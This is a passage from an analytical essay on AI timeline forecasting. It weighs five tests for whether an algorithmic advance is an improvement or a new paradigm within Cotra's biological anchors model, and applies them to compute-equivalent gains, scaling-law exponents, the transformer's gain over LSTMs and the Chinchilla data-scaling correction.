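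He also argues that forecasters can extrapolate from LLMs even if LLMs never become AGI. In the past, new paradigms let scaling continue after the old one had stopped turning compute into results efficiently. Labs have little reason to risk switching to a replacement while LLMs are still improving. If LLMs stall, he expects a few months of confusion while labs try the proposals they already have, and then progress to resume from the same point at the same rate. This requires one of those proposals to work, which the Lindy estimate doesn't guarantee, since its median wait is nine or sixteen years.

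Even the slower estimate would change Cotra's treatment of the leftover 10%, where she assumed that no breakthrough would make TAI possible before 2100. Deep learning was ten years old in 2020, so the same formula gives an 89% chance of another discovery of that size by 2100. If every such discovery were enough for TAI, and developers could afford to use it, her probability for 2100 would rise from 78% to about 87%.

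## Tests for telling an improvement from a new paradigm

Alexander and Yudkowsky looked at the same years of AI research and disagreed about whether the paradigm had changed, largely because they had different standards for what counts as a change. At least five standards appear in the literature on timelines and algorithmic progress, often without anyone stating them. Each can serve as a test:

- Reach: could the old method get the same result with more compute?
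- Constancy: is the new method worth the same multiple of compute at every scale?
- Descent: is the new method a descendant of modern machine learning?
- Trend: is the gain about as large as past progress would predict?
- Effort: could a competent team have found the method within a few years?

Answering yes to one of these tests suggests that an invention is an improvement, and answering no suggests that it is a new paradigm. The same invention can get a yes on one test and a no on another because the tests concern different parts of Cotra's model.

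### Reach

Cotra's calculation starts from the amount of compute needed to produce a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and later methods reduce that amount. A finite starting amount exists only if the 2020 methods could produce such a model with enough compute, and it is hard to decide how much compute is enough.

*Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, shows what happens if there is no limit on what counts as algorithmic progress. A program could in principle play perfect Go by searching the whole tree of possible games. Nobody will ever have the compute to run it, but with that program as the baseline, every real Go program counts as algorithmic progress. If AIXI is the baseline for general intelligence, no invention in AI could ever be a new paradigm.

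Limiting the compute avoids the absurd conclusion. A Go board has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, so even at one FLOP per position, an exhaustive search would take about 10^129 times as much compute as Cotra's estimate for all of evolution. That estimate, 10^41 FLOP, can serve as the limit, so that the old method passes if it could get the result with no more than that. This limit fits Cotra's model because the leftover 10% of probability begins where the evolution hypothesis ends.

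Chess is a harder case than Go. It has roughly 5 × 10^44 legal positions, too many to visit with 10^41 FLOP. But Erdil's correction for the possibility that evolution was unusually lucky could raise the limit to 10^47 FLOP. That would give a program about 200 FLOP for each position, which might be enough to solve the game. Whether all later chess engines count as improvements on exhaustive search would then depend on how lucky evolution was.

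Whether a new method counts as an improvement or a new paradigm also depends on the level of performance used to compare it with the old one. Fritz won the world computer chess championship in 1995. Paul Christiano, in comments that Astral Codex Ten reprints, estimated that a modern engine, with twenty more years of software progress, could have won it with about 50 times less compute. He could not give a similar factor for the playing strength of 2015, because in practice nobody can scale the old programs up that far. A forecaster who measures progress at a level the old method has already reached will always find that the old method can reach it, and so will always classify the new method as an improvement.

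Mark Xu, another commenter, described each algorithm as having an "effective compute regime", a range in which extra compute makes it better and above which returns diminish steeply. In this account, new algorithms often perform much like old ones within the old range, and their main advantage is a wider range. If Xu is right, a small-scale test will show a modest gain, and the old method will fail the reach test only at scales where few people have tried it.

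Xu was replying to Vanessa Kosoy, who had asked whether ELIZA-style chatbots could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. ELIZA, from the 1960s, followed a hand-written script, so a faster computer would not improve its answers. Using the extra compute to search through billions of scripts would be a different method. The reach test must therefore specify how the old method uses additional compute. It must also specify what training data the old method can use, since Kosoy doubted that older image classifiers could match current ones on the same data, however much compute they had.

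A limit of 10^41 FLOP is also very generous. On the assumptions used earlier, the largest budget in 2100 buys about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. An old method that needs 10^38 FLOP passes the test even though nobody could run it this century. If a new method then reduces the compute needed to 10^30 FLOP, it counts as an improvement under the reach test, but it also fits Cotra's description of a breakthrough.

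### Compute-equivalent gain

The constancy test requires expressing a better method as a multiple of compute. The standard measure is compute-equivalent gain, a term from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare techniques that improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser, but the benchmarks for these techniques had incompatible units.

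Their procedure starts with a model trained as efficiently as possible using compute C. They measure its performance with and without the technique, then estimate C′, the training compute needed to reach the better score without the technique. The gain is C′ ÷ C. If a model with the technique does as well as an ordinary model trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues calculated gains from published results, and most were above 5 and some above 20. But a technique's gain varies by benchmark. Training a model on human examples and ratings was worth more than 3,900 times the compute for following instructions, more than 130 times on some other language tasks, and nothing on many others. Cleaner technical training data was worth about 5 times the compute on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67 times on mathematics. Davidson and colleagues did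 not determine how the gains would change as training runs grew.

Later work applied the measure to whole training methods, where scaling laws make it possible to calculate the gain at any scale. A common form is

**Error = E + A × C^(−α)**

Here C is training compute and E is the floor, the error that remains no matter how much compute the method gets. A sets the size of the reducible error, and the exponent α sets how fast that error falls as compute grows.

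A new method with a constant gain of k does with compute C what the old method does with kC. Substituting gives

**New error = E + A × (kC)^(−α) = E + (A × k^(−α)) × C^(−α)**

The floor and the exponent stay the same, and only the coefficient A gets smaller. The change can look tiny because, with α at 0.05, a tenfold gain in compute lowers the reducible error by 11%.

### Gains that grow with scale

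A change in the exponent has a different effect. Suppose the floor is zero and the new method raises the exponent from α to β. The two error curves cross at some scale, and it is convenient to measure compute in multiples of that crossing scale. The old method then matches the new one when its compute C′ satisfies C′^(−α) = C^(−β), which means C′ = C^(β/α). Dividing by C gives

**Gain = C^(β/α − 1)**

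*Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) derives the same relation and shows that if the exponent doubles, the old method needs the square of the new method's compute. This holds when compute is measured as a multiple of the compute at which the curves cross. If they cross at 10^18 FLOP and the new method uses 10^20, or 100 times as much, the old method needs 10,000 times as much, or 10^22 FLOP. Squaring the raw number of FLOP would wrongly give 10^40.

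The next table uses exponents of 0.05 and 0.06. It has two columns of gains because the literature measures them in two ways. Davidson and colleagues fix the compute of the new method and calculate how much the old one would need to match its performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* fixes the compute of the old method and calculates how much the new one would need, which changes the formula to C^(1 − α/β).

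| Compute, in multiples of the crossing scale | Gain with the new method's compute fixed | Gain with the old method's compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−4 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^4 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 10^10 | 100 | 46 |

The two conventions agree when the gain is constant. When the gain grows, a forecaster has to use the convention that fits each side of the comparison between required and affordable compute. Cotra's 2020 requirement is an amount of compute for the old method, so the right-hand column applies to it. Effective compute starts from the physical compute that the new method uses, so the middle column applies to it.

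The scale at which researchers measure the gain matters much more than the convention. Suppose the curves cross at 10^18 FLOP and researchers compare the methods at 10^22, where the gain is about 5 or 6. Cotra's medium-horizon median is 3 × 10^34 FLOP. If both curves held that far, the gain there would be about 560, and the requirement would fall to about 5 × 10^31. The researchers would have underestimated the gain roughly a hundredfold, even with no mistake in their experiment. Had they tested below 10^18 FLOP, they would have found the new method worse and might have abandoned it.

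A new method can also have a lower floor. If a language model predicts each word from only the two words before it, then even with unlimited text and compute, its error falls only to the uncertainty that remains once those two words are known. A model that reads the whole page can go below that. Suppose the old floor is 1.9 and the new one is 1.7. The old method can't reach a target of 1.8 with any amount of compute, so there is no finite gain, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats the gain as undefined in such cases. For a target slightly above the old floor, the gain is finite but enormous, because with α at 0.05, halving the distance to the floor takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

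The effects of a floor and an exponent are hard to separate in data. If researchers fit a curve without a floor to data that has one, their estimate of the exponent is the true exponent multiplied by 1 − E/L, where E is the floor and L is the current error. With a floor of 2, the estimate is half the true exponent at an error of 4 and a third of it at an error of 3. A method that has already reached a lower error can therefore appear to have a worse exponent than it really has.

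### Constancy

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, classify advances by this difference. Compute-independent advances give similar gains at low and high compute, while compute-dependent ones give large gains at high compute but do little, or even harm, at low compute. They trained small language models at two sizes and found that the advances they had labelled compute-independent gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. Those labelled compute-dependent made the smaller model worse and left the larger one about level with the baseline. This result fits their definition, but the experiment did not reach a scale at which those methods gave a clear benefit. They describe the division between low and high compute as a continuum, so the labels need a stated range of scales.

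Mixture-of-experts is a hard case for the constancy test. Sanderson and colleagues call it compute-dependent and put its gain at about 7. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* counts it as a constant gain of 2, based on earlier comparisons. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* disputes this, citing newer studies that find a gain that grows with scale. One of them puts the gain at 7 for a run of 10^22 FLOP, and another puts it at 20 for a run of only 10^20 FLOP. The newer evidence is against a constant gain, but the studies disagree too much for the test to settle the case yet.

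A method can fail the constancy test without being important. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard transformer with one whose depth increases during training. The growing network had a better scaling exponent. Its gain was equivalent to 1.55 times the compute at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 times at 1.2 × 10^21, and is projected to reach 2.7 times at 10^25. Just normalising the signal between blocks of layers and adding back an earlier block's output also improved the exponent, with a gain equivalent to 1.25 times the compute at 10^20 FLOP. Few people would call either change a new paradigm. A method with a constant gain of 1,000 times would pass the test, although it would change a forecast far more.

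Exponents are also hard to measure accurately. Chen and colleagues tuned each architecture separately, because badly chosen settings can make a method's scaling look worse than it is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates from much smaller runs to estimate a 3,360-fold total gain from better methods at 2023 compute budgets. Changing the gap between the two most important exponents by 25% in either direction changes that estimate to 485 or 35,860.

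There is even less evidence for general capability than for error in predicting text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models capability scores as a linear function of the logarithm of compute. Its main estimate assumes that new methods shift the line up without changing its slope, and therefore that every method passes the constancy test. Checking this would require models built with the same methods at very different scales, which the study leaves for future work.

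The pattern of past gains may also reflect what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the field may have produced methods that work best at large scale because budgets were growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers might instead look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. A forecast that assumes progress would stop when compute growth does could then be wrong.

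A compute-based model can still represent a method that fails the constancy test. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats algorithmic progress as a constant multiplier, but notes that a change of exponent would have the same effect as a change to another growth rate in its model. If a method raises the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06, effective compute is physical compute raised to the power 1.2, so it grows 5.3-fold a year when physical compute grows fourfold. A forecaster can calculate this easily, but would get it wrong by using a fixed multiplier. The test is therefore most useful for checking whether a gain measured in small runs will carry over to large ones.

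### Descent

The descent test takes its wording from Cotra. In a passage quoted in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, she considers a program from a different paradigm that "can't be usefully considered a descendant of modern machine learning". She was discussing other routes to TAI and did not offer the phrase as a definition of a breakthrough.

A forecaster can apply this test as soon as somebody publishes a method, without training anything. It also fits how people usually talk about paradigms. A system of hand-written logical rules and a neural network trained on examples belong to different traditions, regardless of how much compute each needs.

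AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom in 2012, is a difficult case for a test based on descent from earlier methods. It was a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each parameter should change, and researchers had been training such networks to read handwritten digits since the late 1980s. By this test, AlexNet was an improvement within an existing paradigm. Yet deep learning is one of the main examples people give of a paradigm shift, and it is central to Yudkowsky's argument that a forecaster in 2006 could not have extrapolated to 2021. The test also applies too broadly, because a forecaster who goes back far enough can find an ancestor for almost any method.

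Systems that combine several earlier methods are also hard to classify. AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search, which is much older than deep learning. Yudkowsky asked what would happen to Cotra's estimates if the first successful design had a significant component that was not a neural network. The word "usefully" in her phrase leaves room for judgement, but it doesn't specify how large the other component has to be for the design to count as a new paradigm.

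A method's ancestry is also a poor guide to how much compute it needs. An architecture that made the genome hypothesis true would still be a neural network, but it would reduce the long-horizon median by about 4.5 orders of magnitude, while a program unrelated to machine learning might save only a factor of two. The descent test helps decide whether Cotra's formula, with its parameters and data points, still describes what developers are doing, but the size of the change has to be estimated separately.

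### Trend

The trend test needs a rate of past progress, such as the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues measured for language models. At a steady rate, a gain of k is worth

**Time = log₂(k) × halving time**

A tenfold gain is 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months of normal progress at a halving time of eight months. The confidence interval for the halving time, about 5 to 14 months, gives a range of 17 to 47 months. With the two-year halving time that Cotra chose for the medium-horizon hypothesis, the same gain equals nearly seven years of progress. So a tenfold gain that might have looked like a new paradigm in 2020 now looks like about two years of normal progress.

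With this test, a forecaster can check directly whether the yearly rate already covers an invention. If it does, adding the invention separately would count it twice. But a gain can be compared with either the total for a typical year or the gain from a typical invention. A tenfold gain is large but not extraordinary by the first comparison, and very unusual by the second. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found in its experiments that most individual changes were worth less than 1.5 times the compute, and only a few came near or above 2.

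Multiplying the gains from separate inventions also overstates their combined effect. In those experiments, the product of the individual gains was 21.7, but all the changes together gave 7.9. Some of the changes probably depend on one another, so removing one from a modern model hurts performance more than lacking it did in an old model. A forecaster who multiplies separately measured gains to get the expected trend will set it too high, which makes a new invention look more ordinary than it is.

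An average rate of progress is a poor guide when progress varies greatly between problems. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) reports that Sherry and Thompson's survey of algorithms, which supported Grace's warning, found dramatic speedups for 14% of problems and minimal improvement for about half. A later analysis of the same problems found minimal improvement in memory use for 80%. A gain far above the average is therefore normal for a few problems but would be very surprising for most others.

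The measured trend also depends on which older method is used for comparison. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the same series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers with two older methods. Their gain over LSTMs, an older kind of language model, grows by about 63% a year, but their gain over ordinary transformers does not grow if mixture-of-experts is counted as a constant gain of 2.

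A single invention can therefore look like a trend. With exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, and compute growing fourfold a year, the gain grows by a factor of 4^0.2, or 1.32, each year. A forecaster who compared each year's largest model with the old method would see progress of 32% a year, even if nobody had discovered anything since the original change of exponent. That is about the rate Cotra and Davidson assumed for all algorithmic progress. The forecaster might reasonably extrapolate the 32% for as long as compute kept growing, but this progress would end if compute stopped growing, whereas progress from a stream of new discoveries might continue.

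Past trends also include earlier breakthroughs. The period that Ho and colleagues studied includes the invention of the transformer, so their eight-month halving time averages over at least one large change. Another change of that size may therefore fit the existing trend.

### Effort

Cotra's baseline includes methods that researchers could find with a few years of work, so the effort test determines whether a method belongs in the 2020 requirement or in later progress. It is the only one of the five tests based on how hard a method was to discover.

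Residual connections, for example, add a layer's input to its output, which makes it possible to train networks with more than a hundred layers. The idea takes about a line of code, and researchers used it to great effect in 2015. That is three years of work for a team that started with AlexNet in 2012, which is within Cotra's allowance, but 26 years for a team that started with the digit-reading networks of 1989. Very few people in 1989 had the computers to try a hundred layers, though, so researchers had little reason to look for a way to train them. With plenty of compute, they might have found the idea much sooner.

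Forethought argues that a method whose gain grows with scale gets easier to discover as compute becomes cheaper, because even a poor implementation will beat a well-tuned version of the old method. With the exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, even a perfect version of the new method does worse than the old one below the crossing scale. Suppose a careless first version wastes four fifths of its compute. At 10^4 times the crossing scale, it does slightly worse than the old method, so researchers might drop it. At 10^10 times the crossing scale, the old method would need about 14 times as much compute to match it.

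Carl Shulman similarly argued, in a comment reprinted on Astral Codex Ten, that AI researchers have generally developed new paradigms once they had enough compute to experiment with. Cotra's thought experiment gives the researchers of 2020 a vast amount of compute from the start. If Shulman is right, they would soon discover many methods that the real field took much longer to find. These methods would be part of the 2020 baseline under the effort test, but they would count as new paradigms under the constancy test because their gains grow with scale.

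Nobody can rerun history to check such claims. Inventions, particularly short ones, tend to look easy afterwards, and the answer depends on whether the competent team has five people or five thousand. The actual discovery date gives some evidence. If researchers found a method by 2023, it was clearly within three years' reach of the whole field. A later date is weaker evidence that the method was out of reach, because the field may have lacked the compute to notice it.

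### How the tests compare

The invented change from 0.05 to 0.06 shows how the tests can give different results. Suppose the curves cross at 10^16 FLOP and a lab trains a model with 10^26 FLOP. The old method could match it with 10^28 FLOP, far below 10^41, so the new method is an improvement under the reach test. It is a new paradigm under the constancy test, because its gain grows from 1 at the crossing to 100 at 10^26 FLOP. The gain is unremarkable under the trend test if it grew by 32% a year, but a forecaster who first noticed it at full size would see more than four years of progress at once. The descent and effort tests require information beyond the two error curves.

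| Test | What it gets right | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Establishes whether there is a finite requirement for later methods to reduce | Every method passes without a compute limit; the answer changes with the target and the data, and nobody can run the old method near a limit of 10^41 FLOP |
| Constancy | Shows whether a gain measured in small runs will hold in large ones | Minor changes can fail and huge constant gains can pass; small errors in the exponents have large effects |
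| Descent | Needs no measurements and can be applied as soon as a method appears | Has little connection to compute; almost any method has an ancestor, and some have several |
| Trend | Shows whether a yearly rate already includes the gain | The rate depends on the method used for comparison and already contains past breakthroughs |
| Effort | Separates methods that belong in the 2020 baseline from later progress | Relies on an alternative history that nobody can observe; more compute can make the same method much easier to find |

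## The transformer and scaling laws under these tests

The exponent probably did change in 2017, when language researchers began replacing recurrent networks with the transformer. That was three years before Cotra's report, so the transformer is part of the 2020 baseline and doesn't count toward later progress. Cotra gives transformers as an example of the networks that developers would scale up to the size of a brain. But anyone building the same kind of model in 2016 would have had to account for an architecture that did not exist yet.

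### What the transformer replaced

A recurrent network reads text in order, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it combines the new token with a hidden state, a list of numbers that carries forward information from earlier text. The standard version was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, whose gates control what the hidden state keeps. Reading in order has two drawbacks. The hundredth step cannot start until the ninety-ninth has finished, so more chips do little to speed up the processing of a single text. Information from the first token also has to last through 99 updates before it can affect the hundredth.

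Many recurrent networks also had a mechanism called attention, which let them look directly at distant positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) kept attention and removed the recurrence. In a transformer, every position in the text produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The network multiplies a position's query with the keys of all the positions it may look at, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. The position then receives the weighted average of the corresponding values. The original design does this eight times in parallel in each layer, then passes each position through a small ordinary network, and stacks six such layers. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the model adds a pattern of numbers to each token to mark its position.

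During training, a transformer can process all the positions in a text at once, and it connects any two positions in a single step. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on translation, scored by overlap with human translations. Their smaller model scored 27.3 points from English to German after 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP of training. A combination of several recurrent models had scored 26.3 with 55 times as much compute, and a single recurrent model of the same type had scored 24.6 with seven times as much. Both ratios understate the gain because the transformer also scored higher, but the 55-fold ratio also overstates it because combining several models is an inefficient use of compute. From English to French, the smaller transformer scored lower than several older models, and only the larger one outscored them all.

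The 61-fold gain in translation that Hernandez and Brown reported also came from the transformer, which they compared with a recurrent network from 2014. The evidence on ordinary algorithmic progress available to Cotra therefore already included the switch from recurrent networks to transformers.

### Measuring the gain over recurrent networks

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to identify the inventions behind the roughly 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' trend. They first took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped out its newer features one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Moving the normalisation step from after each block to before it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Using the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent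 reduced it by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding position by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. Changes to the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

They also built a transformer with four features returned to roughly their 2017 state. It needed 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one, whereas multiplying the separate gains from each feature predicted 3.55 times as much. By this measure, several years of well-known refinements reduced the compute needed by about a quarter.

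In the second set of experiments, Gundlach and colleagues compared how architectures scale by training LSTMs and transformers on web text, from about 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for the transformers. They subtracted an assumed floor of 1.9 from the error and fitted a power law to the remainder. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the transformer with 2017 features and 0.093 for the modern transformer. Switching architectures therefore changed the slope much more than the later refinements did.

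The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an error of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach an error of 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this to a gain of about 77-fold at the largest training budgets of 2017.

In their estimated total of 3,360 at the budgets of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, or 72% on a logarithmic scale. A correction to the balance between model size and data gives 3.7, mixture-of-experts gives 2 by their reading of earlier work, and the refinements give the rest. (The first version of the study, from 2025, put the total at 6,930. A revision in November 2026 lowered it.)

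Most of this gain depends on growing compute budgets. Using numbers from the study's first version, Forethought calculated a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 with compute growing as it actually did. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, and almost all of that would still have come from the switch to transformers.

### How reliable the estimate is

Epoch AI finds it plausible that the gain depends on scale, but is wary of relying on one paper that extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. An exponent measured at one scale may not hold at another. Earlier studies have mixed results. Gundlach and colleagues cite a speech study that found a steeper exponent for transformers than for LSTMs, and a translation study that found little difference between transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids.

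The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. The recommended LSTM recipe included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, yet removing it lowered one model's error from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a better recipe could narrow the gap or change the slope.

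The training texts were only 128 tokens long, which favours the LSTM because the transformer's direct connections between distant positions should help most on long texts. With one bias in each direction, the claim that the gain grows with scale seems fairly safe, but the factor of 352 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The study also measures only error in predicting text, and it barely examines data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's site in September 2026, combined model recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained each combination with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the results on fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. Better data was worth a factor of 12 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. Every recipe was already a transformer, so the comparison covers only changes made after the switch to transformers,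 and it agrees with Gundlach and colleagues that the later changes to models were modest. The experimenters suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can train on a lot of poor text without harm.

### What remains when the transformer is in the baseline

These results bear on the speed of progress after 2020. Dividing the total of 3,360 by the 352 from the switch leaves a factor of about 9.5, nearly all from the six years after 2017. At that rate, the required compute halves every 22 months, close to the two years Cotra chose for her medium-horizon hypothesis. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a slower gain of 1.24-fold a year from recipes alone, and 1.57-fold when data also improves. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar conclusion from a rougher survey. Its guess is that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart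 from the transformer and its proper tuning, add up to less than a tenfold gain.

Cotra's halving times, which look far too slow beside the rates in most later studies, may have been about right for changes to a transformer's architecture and training algorithm. Her forecast still has a problem, because data and later stages of training also reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability, and a forecaster has to count them somewhere. But applying Ho and colleagues' rate to Cotra's compute requirement would count part of the transformer's gain twice, because their rate includes the switch to transformers and her requirement already starts from them.

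### Where a forecaster in 2016 could have put it

Cotra allows for a few years' work, so the transformer, published in 2017, passes the effort test for 2016. Its main ingredients, including attention and the residual connections around each layer, had already been published by 2016. Compute was not an obstacle either, since Vaswani and colleagues trained their smaller model in twelve hours on eight GPUs. The 2016 compute requirement should therefore have been the amount a transformer needs.

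But nobody in 2016 could have estimated that amount. A forecaster would have had measurements from recurrent and convolutional networks, and a definition under which a better method might be a year away, but no indication of how much better it would be. Including an undiscovered method in the baseline helps only if the forecaster can guess how large an improvement it will bring.

Suppose this forecaster concludes that a transformative LSTM would need 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the same as Cotra's medium-horizon median. With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, the transformer's gain nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. If both fitted curves continued to hold at larger scales, the gain at 3 × 10^34 FLOP would be about a million, and the requirement would fall to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. In 2017 the forecaster hears about the transformer and applies the 77-fold gain that holds at the largest compute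 budgets of the day, which lowers the requirement only to 4 × 10^32 FLOP.

The factor of a million is not a reliable measurement, because it is extrapolated about seventeen orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. It does show how wrong a constant multiplier can be. It is also a thousand times larger than the maximum reduction Cotra's cap allows in the medium-horizon requirement over eighty years.

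The other tests give conflicting results on whether the transformer was an improvement or a new paradigm. It is an improvement by the descent test, because it clearly descends from earlier machine learning, borrowing most of its parts and using the usual gradient descent for training. But it fails the constancy test, because its gain grows with scale.

For the trend test, a 77-fold gain equals a little over four years of progress at Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time, or more than eleven years at the 22-month halving time that remains when the transformer is excluded.

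The result of the reach test depends on which transformer the LSTM has to match. Gundlach and colleagues' fits put the floor close to 1.9 for both architectures, which suggests that an LSTM could eventually match any transformer, though runs this small are weak evidence about a floor. On the fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 10^31 FLOP to match a transformer trained with 10^26, the scale of recent models. That is well under the limit of 10^41 FLOP set by the evolution hypothesis, so at this scale the transformer counts as an improvement. To match a transformer trained with 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the scale of Cotra's forecast, an LSTM would need about 7 × 10^42, which is over the limit and makes the transformer a new paradigm.

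Counting FLOP also ignores time. An LSTM has to work through each text in order, so a run could require a feasible number of FLOP and still take far too long. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* similarly argues that the main value of later changes to models may have been to make larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping big runs stable and within memory limits.

A forecaster in 2016 would probably have done best to treat the scaling exponent as uncertain, by giving some probability to a new architecture with a steeper slope and calculating its gain at the scale of the compute requirement instead of the scale of experiments at the time. A halving time with a cap can't represent this possibility, but a very wide distribution over the requirement can do so crudely, which is a point in favour of the wide distributions Cotra used.

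### Scaling laws as knowledge about methods

Developers can build and train a transformer, whereas a scaling law only describes what happens when they train networks of different sizes. The law enters the forecast by helping to set K and α, the constants in Cotra's formula that determine how much data a model needs. It can also save compute, because developers who know the law can choose better sizes for their runs.

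The scaling law available to Cotra came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that error fell smoothly, following a power law, as model size, data and compute increased. At a fixed number of parameters, varying the network's depth and width over a wide range changed the error by only a few per cent.

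Kaplan and colleagues gave two different answers to how data should grow with model size. To avoid a penalty from overfitting, where a model memorises its training text at the expense of learning general patterns, data has to grow as the 0.74 power of model size. A model eight times larger therefore needs about five times as much text. To make the best use of a fixed compute budget, they recommended using ten times more compute to train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much data, so data grows as just the 0.37 power of model size. Cotra weighed both exponents against theoretical results implying an exponent of 1, and settled on 0.8.

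The recommendation to use compute mostly for model size encouraged developers to build very large models such as GPT-3, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) showed that this recommendation was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found that size and data should grow at equal rates. They then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times as much data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

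According to later explanations summarised by Gundlach and colleagues, the error arose because Kaplan and colleagues used small models, left some parameters out of their count, and kept the warm-up phase at the start of training the same length for every run.

The usual rule of thumb from this work is 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains where a fixed ratio comes from. The formula for error has one term for model size and another for data:

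**Error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β**

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. (This α is an exponent for error, different from the α in Cotra's formula.) Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a fixed compute budget fixes N × D. The error is lowest when α × A ÷ N^α equals β × B ÷ D^β. If α and β are equal, this simplifies to D ÷ N = (B ÷ A)^(1/α), which doesn't depend on compute. With an exponent of 0.35 and B at 2.85 times A, the ratio is 20 tokens per parameter.

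### Cheaper for a given error, dearer for a given size

This finding lowers the compute needed to reach a given error but raises the compute recommended for a model of a given size, as Gopher illustrates. Taking Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens as four times Gopher's, Gopher was trained on about 350 billion tokens and used 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. By Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula, a run that better balanced parameters and data could have reached the same error with 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3.7 times less. But a model with Gopher's 280 billion parameters should now be trained on 5.6 trillion tokens, which takes 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, 16 times what Gopher used.

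The saving looks like algorithmic progress, and Gundlach and colleagues count it as such, although no architecture or optimiser had changed. It also fails the constancy test, since their formula puts the gain close to 1 at 10^19 FLOP and at about 7 at 10^23, after which it grows roughly as the square root of compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake lasted two years partly because it wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

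Cotra starts from a model size derived from the brain, so the finding raises her estimate. For her central model of 3 × 10^14 parameters, her formula gives about 6.5 × 10^14 data points, which would take 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP to train on if each lasts one subjective second. (Yudkowsky's figure of 10^13 rounds of training would give 10^29 FLOP.) At 20 tokens per parameter, the same model needs 6 × 10^15 tokens.

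| Rule for the amount of data | Data for 3 × 10^14 parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, best use of compute | 10^12 tokens | 2 × 10^27 |
| Cotra, one-second horizon | 6.5 × 10^14 data points | 6.5 × 10^30 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 6 × 10^15 tokens | 10^31 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | 2 × 10^17 tokens | 3.5 × 10^32 |

(The rows in tokens assume six FLOP per parameter per token. Cotra's row uses her own figure of 10^16 FLOP per subjective second.)

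If Cotra had followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice on the best use of compute, her requirement would have been more than three orders of magnitude lower, and the 2022 correction would have invalidated it. She instead chose an exponent near 1, which put her within a factor of two of the later rule.

The last row differs so much because the fitted exponents, 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, are not quite equal. The best ratio therefore rises with scale, to more than 600 tokens per parameter for a model this large. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) notes that other groups have also found roughly equal growth in model size and data, so the row mostly shows the risk of extrapolating from slightly different exponents. It adds that the best ratio depends on the data, and that higher-quality text needs fewer tokens per parameter.

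Forecasters changed their estimate of the compute a transformative model would have needed in 2020 because they learned more about methods they already had; the actual requirement did not change. A forecaster who records the correction only as an algorithmic gain after 2020 gets the direction of the change wrong for a model of fixed size.

### Tokens and subjective seconds

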